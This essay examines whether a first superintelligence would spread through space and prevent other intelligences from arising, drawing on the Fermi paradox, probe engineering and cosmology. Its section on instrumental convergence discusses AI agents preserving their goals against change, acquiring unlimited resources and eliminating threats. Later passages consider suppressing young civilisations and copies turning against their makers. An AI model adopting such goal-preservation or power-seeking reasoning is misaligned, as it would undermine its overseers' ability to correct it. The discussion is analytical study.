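# Would a first superintelligence prevent other intelligences from arising?

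## What does the argument claim, and what is the alternative?

One view is that the first sufficiently powerful mind would spread through all the space it can reach, and that no other intelligence would then arise there independently. This view combines an argument from astronomy, about why nobody from another star has settled the Earth, with the expectation that machines will one day far exceed human abilities. The opposing view is that minds stay near the human level, so civilisations remain around their home stars or destroy themselves, and many can arise, one after another, in the same galaxy.

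The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2009), defined a superintelligence as a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". Human-level intelligence means minds, biological or artificial, with roughly the abilities of humans and their institutions. Bostrom expected that getting from human-level machines to superintelligence would take much less time than reaching human-level machines. He listed the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on, among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly. The argument depends on a narrower category, strong superintelligence, which can build such probes and also keep its goals stable over very long times. A mind could outperform every human without having goals that stable.

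The claim has four links, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. A strong superintelligence arises somewhere before any rival does.
2. It expands, which means that it keeps spreading to new stars and lasts while it does so.
3. It reaches other places before rivals have arisen there.
4. No independent intelligence arises where it has settled.

The process can extend only as far as the reachable region, the part of the universe that something leaving now could ever arrive at as space expands. The result within that region is preclusion, the prevention of new independent intelligences. Preclusion does not require hostility, because a settler could keep new minds from evolving simply by occupying the habitable planets or using up their matter.

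Some writers assert the whole chain at once. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson described descendants of humanity expanding at close to the speed of light, "easily overpowering any less developed life in the way". He claimed only that the chance of reaching that point within a million years is better than one in a thousand. *The Second Superintelligence*, a personal essay, expresses the expectation that the first superintelligence will expand rapidly and pre-empt its competitors. Neither passage establishes the separate links, and the whole chain is less probable than any one of them. If each of the four links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a chance of about 41 per cent.

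If the expansion link fails because the first superintelligence stays where it arose and leaves others alone, a later one may still expand and prevent more from arising in the region. The claim that the first superintelligence will prevent others is therefore harder to defend than the claim that some superintelligence will eventually be the last to arise independently.

### Fermi, Hart and Tipler

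The astronomical half of the argument is usually named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, examined letters that the three surviving guests wrote about the lunch in 1984. They recalled discussing whether interstellar travel is feasible, and none of them reported that Fermi doubted that other civilisations exist. Herbert York remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to attempt it. Two of these suggestions make up the alternative view, that civilisations stay at home or perish. Gray proposed renaming the paradox after the people who published the argument. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016)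 that the history of a name does not affect whether the problem is real.

Gray was referring to Michael Hart and Frank Tipler. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) began with what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He reasoned that if there were others in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised it, as humans colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. He considered and rejected the other possible explanations, namely that space travel is physically infeasible, that the others chose not to come, that they have not had time, or that they came and did not stay.

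Hart used a short calculation to argue that interstellar travel is physically feasible. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of the speed of light, c, has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 Fc². If a third of that energy becomes kinetic energy, the ship needs 2.14 times its own mass in fuel to reach its speed, so the ship and fuel together have a mass of 3.14M. The ship also has to carry the fuel for stopping, which multiplies the total by 3.14 again, to 9.88M. It therefore sets out with about nine times its own mass in fuel, which Hart considered modest.

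The argument about time compares how long settlers would take to cross the Galaxy with the Galaxy's age. The disc is about 100,000 light-years across, so a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed would cross it in a million years. If settlers pause at each star for as long as the last voyage took, the frontier advances at half that speed and the crossing takes two million years. Hart, who measured outwards from the Sun and counted most of the Galaxy, got 650,000 years without stops and roughly double that with them. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, which is 5,000 periods of two million years. If other civilisations exist but have not had time to reach us, then some 5,000 of these periods must have passed before the first starfaring species appeared, and humans must have followed within one.

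In 1980 Tipler replaced the settlers with machines. His probe carries a universal constructor, a machine that can make any device, including itself, given the materials and a program. Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out von Neumann probes* quotes his description. The underlying theory came from the mathematician John von Neumann. Robert Freitas, in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, judged that a fairly small number of such probes could search the whole Milky Way, given enough time. Tipler estimated that probes using the rockets of his day would cross the Galaxy in under 300 million years, or 3 per cent of its age. Speaking later to The Independent, he imagined probes travelling at 90 per cent of light speed, which would take about five years between neighbouring stars. Copying time limits the benefit of this speed. If each probe spends a century copying itself,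 the frontier advances about 4.5 light-years every 105 years and crosses the disc in some 2.3 million years, no faster than Hart's slow ships with their shorter stops.

Estimates of the crossing time vary widely, but most are short compared with the time available. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, gave a range of one million to 100 million years. He compared this with calculations that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.9 billion years older than the Earth, and added that the puzzle would remain even if self-replicating probes proved impossible. William Newman and Carl Sagan had argued that the crossing would take about ten billion years if a civilisation's population does not grow. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, found that earlier work had overstated the maximum crossing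 time, which they put below one billion years.

None of this settles whether anyone would make the journey. Gray pointed out that the argument tacitly assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that the Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that the Galaxy would stay full for millions or billions of years. Any of these assumptions could be false, and the preclusion claim depends on all of them. If settlers skip some worlds or abandon them, new minds can arise there however fast the ships are.

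Hart and Tipler inferred from an unsettled Earth that there were no other civilisations. The preclusion claim is that one expanding civilisation would prevent others from arising after it. Hart also argued in this direction, concluding that cultures descended from ours will probably occupy most of the habitable planets in the Galaxy. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the reasoning from the Galaxy to the universe with a simple model of how expanding fronts fill space. The fourth link is a premise of that model, namely that regions a front has transformed "cease to contribute observers". The model can therefore show how fast the fronts would spread, but not that no new mind would arise behind them.

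Hart's paper does not involve superintelligence, and Tipler required only a machine "with intelligence comparable to the human level". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's later book, beings with human-level intelligence could also take over much of the accessible universe if they were patient, careful about threats to their survival, coordinated as a single agent and unopposed. A superintelligence might develop the technology sooner and meet those conditions more easily. But on this account, human-level intelligence is not itself a barrier to expansion, so the alternative view needs a different barrier.

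### The alternative

The alternative proposes two barriers to expansion. A civilisation may stay within its home planetary system, or a few nearby ones, for as long as it lasts (localisation), or it may destroy itself before it has a lasting foothold elsewhere. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum combined the two ideas in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009). They suggested that exponential growth may not be sustainable for intelligent civilisations, so fast-growing ones collapse, while slower-growing ones may be able to colonise space without having filled the Galaxy yet.

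Either barrier leaves the rest of the Galaxy open, which is why the alternative permits so many more civilisations. The number that exist at one time is the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long each lasts. A book chapter on the National Space Society's website allows for up to 880,000 places where civilisations may have arisen, a speculative figure used here only as an illustration. If they arose evenly over the Galaxy's ten billion years, a new one would appear about every 11,000 years. If each lasted a million years, fewer than 100 would exist at once.

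If the first of those civilisations expands and crosses the Galaxy in two million years, at most about 175 others can arise at the same rate before the frontier has passed everywhere. The true number would be lower because the expansion leaves less and less open territory. If the fourth link holds, no more arise after the crossing. Without expansion, the total reaches 880,000 and keeps rising for as long as suitable planets last.

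### Why one exception is enough

The alternative allows this abundance only on the demanding condition that none of the 880,000 expands. Hart recognised this problem with explanations that rely on behaviour. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet of Vega had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC. Their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and so might those a thousand years after that. Even if the Vegans never changed, their indifference would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. A tendency that holds in 90 per cent of cases is not enough, because the remaining 10 per cent would colonise the Galaxy.

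Wright and colleagues used the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of taking a motive that could plausibly govern one culture of one species and applying it to every culture of every species throughout the history of the Galaxy. Ćirković made the same point about causes. One old civilisation destroying itself in a nuclear war would not explain the empty sky. All of them would have to destroy themselves, which would require a great many separate causes that happen to act alike.

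The probability that no civilisation expands falls as the number of civilisations grows. If each of N civilisations independently has a probability q of never expanding, the probability that none expands is q^N. With three civilisations and q at 90 per cent, this is 73 per cent. With 10,000 civilisations and q at 99 per cent, it is about 2 in 10^44. For an even chance that none of the 10,000 expands, each one's probability of being both inclined and able to expand must be no more than about one in 14,000.

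The calculation depends heavily on N, the number of civilisations. Nicolas Prantzos, in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013), accepted that any of the behavioural explanations may be valid if there are only a few civilisations. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) accepts this for two or three per galaxy, but not for dozens. Wright and colleagues answered that assuming so few largely concedes Hart's conclusion that intelligence is rare. This assumption also gives up the long succession of civilisations that distinguishes the alternative.

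The assumption that civilisations' chances are independent is the weaker one. If something common to all civilisations holds them back, such as a physical obstacle to interstellar travel, their chances of staying local cannot simply be multiplied together, and a very large number could stay local for that one reason. A shared constraint therefore supports the alternative much better than a shared preference does. Self-destruction falls somewhere between the two, since a technology that every civilisation discovers might, but need not, endanger them all. It does avoid the part of Hart's objection that concerns time, because an extinct civilisation has no later generations who might decide to travel.

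One exception might also not fill everything. According to *Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects*, colonisation need not spread evenly, and unsettled pockets can persist for a long time inside a settled galaxy. An independent civilisation would then find itself in such a pocket, because it would probably never have developed in a settled region.

The possibilities reduce to four outcomes, and the last two can occur together, with some civilisations staying at home while others perish.

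| Outcome | What it requires | Where new independent minds can arise |
|---|---|---|
| One expanding civilisation fills the reachable region | All four links hold | Only ahead of its frontier, until it arrives |
| Several expanding civilisations divide the region | Rivals begin to expand before the first frontier reaches them | In the gaps between them, until the frontiers meet |
| Human-level minds stay local | No surviving civilisation ever expands | Around any other suitable star, at any time |
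| Human-level minds destroy themselves | Every civilisation ends before it has a lasting foothold elsewhere | Around any suitable star, perhaps again on the same planet |

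## Would a superintelligence want to expand?

The second step of the argument, expansion, requires a motive as well as the means, and a superintelligence that could cross the Galaxy might see no reason to do so. Nobody has a superintelligence to study, so writers on both sides reason from what goals in general require.

### The case from instrumental convergence

Bostrom holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it implies that a machine's intelligence reveals little about what it wants. He and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote on the subject in 2008, nevertheless expected most agents to pursue some of the same means, even if their goals were very different. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent is more likely to reach its goal if it survives. If someone changes its goal, it will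 stop working towards the original one. With more matter and energy, it can usually do more of whatever it does. Bostrom's list of shared means also includes better technology and improvements to the agent's own thinking. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Bostrom's example of a machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. Even this machine would often have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate potential threats.

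Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) apply this reasoning to whole civilisations in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. If a civilisation values some state of the world, such as the number of happy minds or the amount of knowledge, it can produce more of it with more resources. If it values actions, those use resources too. Sandberg and colleagues also expect mature civilisations to be patient, because they have few dangers left to fear and could pause their own thinking while they wait for results. Impatient civilisations would never undertake projects as long as interstellar travel, so those that act on the largest scale would tend to be patient.

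Safety is another motive for expansion. Sandberg and colleagues call staying at home risky because a superintelligence that stays around one star leaves the rest of the Galaxy to any rival born elsewhere, and the rival could be much larger by the time they meet. Their rough model of interstellar war also suggests a reason to meet rivals early. A large civilisation that attacks a small one that has arisen within its territory must ship weapons between stars, while the small one fights at home. If transport is inefficient enough, the large civilisation does better to ignore newcomers or prevent them from appearing.

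This motive leads to prevention only if the superintelligence regards newcomers as a threat. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), a simulation study of how often intelligence arises, assumes that a superintelligence would probably see an unrelated biological intelligence as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study it. This assumption is plausible for a species with telescopes and rockets, but less so for one about to build its own superintelligence. A species might go from the first stage to the second in a few centuries, while a warning from the far side of the Galaxy would take tens of thousands of years to arrive.

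Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare a superintelligence to a state. A state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A superintelligence with a similar attitude might spare its neighbours, but it would still have a reason to be near them, if only to watch what they build.

### How much survives the philosophical criticism

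Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but most people do not try to become billionaires, because the attempt demands too much and would probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by gathering resources first. Distant stars are an extreme case, because their resources become available only after a long journey and so are useless for any goal the machine can complete sooner.

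Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. In the model, a world W is one way that everything might turn out, and Sia's desires give each world a number, D(W). The expected utility of an act A is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over all worlds, where P_A(W) is the probability of W if she performs A. Gallow draws the desires at random, on three conditions:

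- The expected value of D(W) is the same for every world.
- Values above and below that average are equally likely.
- The value of one world gives no information about the value of another.

Under these conditions, random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts with different expected consequences. If Sia must either send out probes or stay at home, the chance that she prefers to send them is one half.

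Some biases appear when there are more than two options. If the values of worlds follow a normal distribution with the same spread, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible results averages good worlds with bad ones, so it tends to be middling, while an act with a predictable result is more often the best or the worst available. Gallow measures an act's predictability by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results, which is 1 for a certain result and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. Sending self-copying machines into unknown territory seems to leave more to chance than staying put, so this bias probably counts slightly against expansion.

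Sia is also more likely to choose options that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes of random value, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so she will probably wait. This gives some support to expansion, since every new star system brings further decisions. But a superintelligence that stays at home can still launch later, although the expansion of the universe will have carried some galaxies out of reach by then. Gallow warns against reading this bias as a drive to survive. Sia might even prefer repeated rounds of Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game, because each round she survives offers another choice.

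The remaining bias is towards keeping her present desires, which matters here because a strong superintelligence must have stable goals. Suppose that Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Keeping her desires lets her pick the better of two possible worlds, whereas changing them leaves only one. If the values of all three worlds follow the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this result, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the more basic objection that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds that neither the probabilistic nor the fit-based account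 supports the dangerous form of convergence.

Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources, largely because he assumes that how much Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence, values one world is unrelated to how much it values another. On that assumption, Sia is as likely to prefer a world with ten paperclips as a world with a million. But Sandberg and colleagues describe goals for which more of something is better, and a superintelligence with such a goal would place more value on worlds with more resources. The disagreement is therefore largely about which goals a superintelligence would have. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that its desires would be random, but acknowledges that a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task.

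If Gallow is right, a confident prediction that the first superintelligence will expand has little support. The prediction that some superintelligence will expand is much better supported, because only one has to expand, and random desires give every option a real chance of being chosen. Gallow proves that with n options, each option's probability is at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 12.5 per cent when there are four.

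### Reasons to stay at home

A superintelligence might stop expanding once it has enough resources. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that the benefit of additional resources may become so small that there is no incentive to colonise a whole galaxy. He counts returns as diminishing only if they eventually grow more slowly than any root of the resources used, even the hundredth root, as logarithmic returns do. He cites findings that people's well-being rises logarithmically with income, and that wealthy nations gain little well-being from using more resources.

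These findings are about humans and their societies, and a machine that calculates digits of pi need not follow the same curve. Even logarithmic returns never fall to zero. Each doubling of the number of stars adds as much value as the one before, and it takes about 37 doublings to get from one star to a hundred billion. Whether the later doublings are worthwhile depends on the resources they require, and probes that copy themselves would keep that amount low.

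A goal that the superintelligence can fully satisfy is a better reason to stay. Such a mind might still want spare copies of itself in case some fail, but it would not need many. If each copy has a probability p of achieving the goal, at least one of n copies will achieve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 50 per cent, two copies raise the probability to 75 per cent and ten raise it to 99.9 per cent. The formula assumes that copies fail independently, but one disaster could destroy all the copies around a single star. A cautious mind would therefore spread to a few other systems, which still counts as localisation and leaves nearly all of the Galaxy open to others.

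The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio doubt that machines would want to expand. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue that machines need not be aggressive or expansionist because they will not evolve by natural selection, which has rewarded survival of the fittest. Electronic minds might last a billion years, "maybe leading quiet, contemplative lives". This is a good reason not to attribute human ambitions to machines, but it does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which is that machines would want resources because resources are useful for achieving their goals. Rees and Livio also conclude that humans will be unable to fathom the motives of such minds, so it is as hard to predict that they would live quietly as that they would expand.

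Their premise is also open to doubt. Vallstrom argues that AIs would evolve under selection if they met the conditions for it, and that selection would favour cooperation. Machines that copied themselves with inherited differences would meet those conditions. If some machines copy themselves across the stars and others do not, the copiers will eventually outnumber the rest, whatever their makers intended.

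Sergey Popov, in an article published in Russian in May 2026, argues that civilisations will hand their increasingly complex decisions to AI. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), Popov concludes that rational AI would find large-scale expansion unattractive if the main motives for it are irrational ones, such as prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about crewed voyages and symbolic engineering, but replies that what is rational depends on the goal. An AI might reject an empire and, for the same reasons, approve a small probe carrying instruments and an archive, because the probe would serve as an observatory and a backup. Popov's conclusion applies only if the main motives are irrational, so it does not rule out expansion for resources or safety.

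In 2012, John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, that advanced civilisations turn inwards, towards ever denser and more efficient computation. A mind that needs its parts to communicate quickly has a reason to keep them close together. But Ivliev points out that a concentrated computer is vulnerable to a single disaster, and that the same civilisation could devote nearly all its resources to its dense core and a tiny fraction to distant backups. Inward growth would rule out expansion only if additional resources were always more valuable in the core than elsewhere, however much the core already had. According to Ivliev, that requires either no risk of disaster at home or no concern for the long term.

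A superintelligence might also fear its own probes. It could not closely supervise a copy many light-years away, and a copy whose goals had changed could become the kind of rival that expanding for safety was meant to prevent. Ivliev cites Carl Sagan and William Newman's warning that unrestrained self-replicating probes could infect the Galaxy, and that advanced civilisations might avoid building them. He answers that the builders could limit the number of copies, audit them, give each one termination instructions, or send probes that do not copy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues think that decisions made before launch could bind colonies even after contact ends, particularly if the arrangements are self-enforcing. It is uncertain whether copies would stay loyal for millions of years. This fear is a reason for caution about sending copies, but a mind that distrusts its own copies has even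 more reason to distrust strangers' machines.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The aestivation hypothesis of Sandberg and colleagues is that a civilisation might expand and then sleep. (Aestivation is the summer counterpart of hibernation.) The reason is a physical limit on computing called Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Computations that can run backwards avoid this minimum in principle, but any computer must still correct errors and clear memory for reuse, and these steps erase bits.

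The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with the temperature of the surroundings. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, so an erasure takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules. As the universe expands, this radiation will cool for about 1.4 trillion years, to a minimum of about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. The same energy would then allow about 10^30 times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues infer that a civilisation wanting as much computation as possible would collect its materials early and use them late. On their figures, the mass of the Earth would eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now.

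The practical gain would be smaller. They estimate that quantum effects will replace heat as the main source of errors at about 10^-8 kelvin, about 270 billion years from now. A system running at that temperature would gain a factor of about 300 million over one running today, which is still enough to make waiting worthwhile if the argument is sound.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument rests on a mistaken assumption. Erasing a bit moves entropy, or disorder, out of the memory. Sandberg and colleagues assume that this entropy has to go into the background radiation, but it could go into nearby matter that has not yet reached equilibrium. Suppose a civilisation has one hot body and one cold body. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cold body until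 both reach the same temperature. The maximum number of erasures is (S_max − S)/ln 2, where S is the present entropy of the two bodies and S_max is their entropy at equilibrium, both in units of Boltzmann's constant. This number does not depend on the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation cannot perform more erasures by waiting for the sky to cool.

Waiting does pay once all the matter has reached a single temperature, T_R, and the only remaining resource is the difference between that matter and a colder sky at temperature T. If the matter has heat capacity C, the number of possible erasures is then:

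N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

If the matter is ten times as hot as the sky, the final bracket is about 6.7. If the civilisation waits until the ratio is a thousand, the bracket is about 992, nearly 150 times as large. A civilisation that exploited every small temperature difference as it appeared would gain almost nothing after its first round. Even then, it could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use that as a new reservoir, for as long as it had matter for more containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to wait while any accessible matter remains uncontrolled or unused. The cooling sky would give it an additional reason to take control of matter that is otherwise useless.

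They caution that both arguments might fail in a more realistic cosmological model, because their own leaves out the falling density of the background radiation. Their objection still removes the main reason for sleeping now, since the present universe is full of bodies at different temperatures. Both sides of the dispute expect a superintelligence to expand. In the aestivation hypothesis it expands before it sleeps, and in the rebuttal it continues expanding until no accessible matter remains.

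A sleeping civilisation would also need to guard its resources. Sandberg and colleagues note that latecomers could take over its territory, and expect it to leave machines on watch against invaders and wasteful young civilisations. These guards might enforce a ban on launching self-replicating probes. It would be simpler to prevent young civilisations from arising at all, but humanity's existence shows that this has not happened here. If the guards only limited expansion, new minds could still arise inside the territory. A civilisation with modest goals could sleep at home without taking any territory, but others might take everything around it before it woke.

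### Expanding quietly

Ivliev proposes that rational machines would expand without conquering or rebuilding much of the Galaxy. Once a civilisation has AI systems that can maintain and extend industry beyond its home planet, he argues, it can send out backups, archives and observatories using very few resources. His example is a ten-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of light speed. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10^13 joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much energy as sunlight delivers in several hours to a square kilometre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. About 10,000 target systems lie within 100 light-years. Launching one probe a year would cover them in 10,000 years, and if each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

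Ivliev, an independent researcher, proposes that backups are rational if pV > c, where p is the probability per billion years that a disaster destroys a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value that the civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its available energy that the backups would use. This condition favours backups too much, because it assumes that they always work and that energy use is their only drawback. If a backup works with probability r, the expected benefit is prV. The right-hand side should also include the risk that a probe turns against its makers, which could matter far more than the energy use. The condition still shows why a very small programme could appeal to a mind with no interest in empire. Ivliev presents it as part of a hypothesis and supports it only with order-of-magnitude estimates.

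Expansion of this kind may not prevent other intelligences from arising. Ivliev's probes have little mass, use few resources and copy themselves only within set limits. For ethical reasons, they might observe living worlds without landing and build on airless bodies instead. A superintelligence could then spread throughout a region while new intelligences continued to evolve there, because it would not occupy their planets or use up their matter. It would prevent them from arising only if it deliberately suppressed them.

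A quiet network would make suppression easier, because its observatories could detect a new civilisation early and its factories could build whatever was needed to stop it. The superintelligence might leave a young species alone as long as it stayed on its own planet. The choice would be harder once that species began building self-replicating probes, which could consume the resources that the superintelligence's backups depend on.

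## How far could it spread before rivals arose?

A superintelligence that wants to expand can keep rivals from arising only in the places it reaches first. How much of the universe it reaches first depends on how fast its probes travel, how far they can get despite cosmic expansion, and how often other civilisations start to expand. Nobody knows how often that happens, so most models of the race give results for a range of possible rates.

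### Sending probes to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether a civilisation around one star could launch probes at every galaxy within reach. They argued that travel between galaxies differs from travel between stars mainly in taking longer, since a probe that can lie inert between stars can probably lie inert between galaxies too. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, including building small machines that copy themselves. An acorn weighing about a gram, for example, grows into a tree that makes more acorns. They also assumed that people will be able to automate any task they can perform, so the size of a project is not an obstacle in itself.

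The energy comes from the Sun, which gives out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. To collect it, Armstrong and Sandberg would take the planet Mercury apart and turn half its mass into mirrors orbiting the Sun, called a Dyson swarm. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, this material would be equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which is more than mirrors need. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels. They turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful energy, and a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors, which then power more mining. Because the growth is exponential, the whole job takes 31 years, and most of the planet disappears in the last four.

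Fixed launchers, such as magnetic coilguns, would accelerate the probes, so they would need no fuel to depart. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that half of the launcher's energy becomes the probe's kinetic energy.

Stopping is harder, because the probe has to carry the fuel for it. A payload of mass m₁ travelling at speed v needs a total mass m₀ when it starts to brake:

m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(v/c) / (w/c)]

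Here c is the speed of light and w is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust, about 0.04c for nuclear fission, 0.08c for fusion and 0.57c for antimatter. The payload in the main design is a 30-gram replicator, the part that builds copies. To slow it to rest from half the speed of light, a fission rocket needs about a million times the payload's mass, or 31 tonnes. From 80 per cent of light speed, it would need 32 million tonnes, so higher speeds call for rockets with faster exhaust.

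| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Launch mass | Furthest distance reached | Galaxies within reach | Time to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

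The times are based on the launchers receiving all the energy the swarm collects and sending two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, in case some are lost.

On arrival, a replicator would land on an asteroid or planet, build what it needs, and eventually construct its own swarm of mirrors. It would then send probes to nearly every star in its new galaxy at once. In most earlier models, settlers hop from each star to its neighbours, which takes many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their final targets, so two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. A first superintelligence would have to reach the individual planets in each galaxy to prevent rivals from arising there.

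### The engineering doubts

Armstrong and Sandberg named dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They assumed that a probe could survive any smaller impact and could fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre for the journey. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is then:

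R = exp(d × A × ρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies R is about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg rounded up to 40. Since the density is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise R to about 700 trillion. They concluded that travel beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would then become problematic. But by their formula, even with that much dust, a galaxy 300 million light-years away would need only two or three probes, so a civilisation could still spread by shorter journeys.

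Cross-section is a bigger problem for the heavier probes. A column of uranium weighing 35 tonnes and one square centimetre across would be about 18 kilometres long. A more compact fission probe would have a far larger cross-section and would need shielding that the calculation leaves out. Armstrong and Sandberg mentioned the possibility of a disposable shield that flies ahead and ionises incoming particles so that a magnetic field can deflect them. They also noted that dust is much denser inside galaxies, so the launches might have to start from staging points well outside the Milky Way.

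Braking is just as sensitive to small changes. If fission released half as much usable energy as the design assumes, the probe would have to weigh about 9,600 tonnes instead of 31. There may be better ways to stop, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field, but the design does not rely on them.

The replicator may also turn out much heavier than 30 grams. As an upper limit, Armstrong and Sandberg used Freitas's 1980 design, which weighs 500 tonnes and would take 500 years to copy itself. Powering all the launches would then take between 900 and 11,400 years, depending on the rocket, which is still short compared with the journeys. Fuel is a worse problem, because each fission probe would weigh nearly 600 million tonnes, and the uranium they estimate Mercury contains would supply only about 5,000 of the 231 million probes planned. A civilisation with heavy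 replicators would therefore need fusion or antimatter, or have to start with a few thousand galaxies and spread from there.

Their paper says little about copying errors. Storing the instructions is easy, since DNA can hold about 10^21 bits per gram, but they must survive billions of years of radiation and be copied correctly from each machine to the next. Having few generations greatly reduces the risk of error. Suppose that one copy in 10,000 has an error that changes its goals. A line of probes that crosses the Galaxy in 20,000 hops then has only a 14 per cent chance of reaching the far side with its goals intact, while a line with three generations has a 99.97 per cent chance. But probes with changed goals might still expand and occupy the planets where rivals would have evolved, so copying errors threaten the first superintelligence's control of its territory more than they threaten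 preclusion.

### The edge of the reachable region

Most of the universe is out of reach, however good the engineering. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much of it anything leaving now could affect. In the standard cosmological model, dark energy makes space expand at an accelerating rate, so even light leaving now can never reach sufficiently distant galaxies. Ord's distances are comoving, which means they factor out the expansion and use the separations that galaxies have today. Light that set out at the Big Bang could travel 62.9 billion light-years over all time. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, which leaves 16.5 billion for light that sets out now.

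A sphere of that radius around the Earth contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. This is the region that something travelling at the speed of light could reach. Something slower that maintains its speed could reach a proportionally smaller distance. At a tenth of light speed, the radius is 1.65 billion light-years and the volume is a thousandth as large, with about 20 million galaxies.

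Ord assumed that travellers would keep up their speed by stopping along the way and accelerating again. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way, and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. In their calculation, a probe launched at half the speed of light therefore reaches only 4 billion light-years, compared with 8.3 billion under Ord's rule. The frequent stops needed for the longer range require many more generations of copying.

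The boundary is also closing in. Ord estimated that about three galaxies pass out of reach every year. At that rate, a delay of a million years would lose only 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, but a delay of a billion years would lose about 20 per cent. In about 150 billion years, the Local Group will be cut off from all other groups of galaxies, and those groups will become isolated at around the same time. Stars will keep forming for at least a trillion years, and the smallest will burn for trillions. New minds could therefore keep arising in any group that nobody had reached before it was cut off, and no outsider could interfere with them.

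A superintelligence could settle more distant galaxies than it could control. Once a probe has travelled more than half the radius of the reachable region, no report it sends from there can reach home, even at the speed of light. Nearly nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond that distance, and the superintelligence could never find out whether its colonies there had kept its goals.
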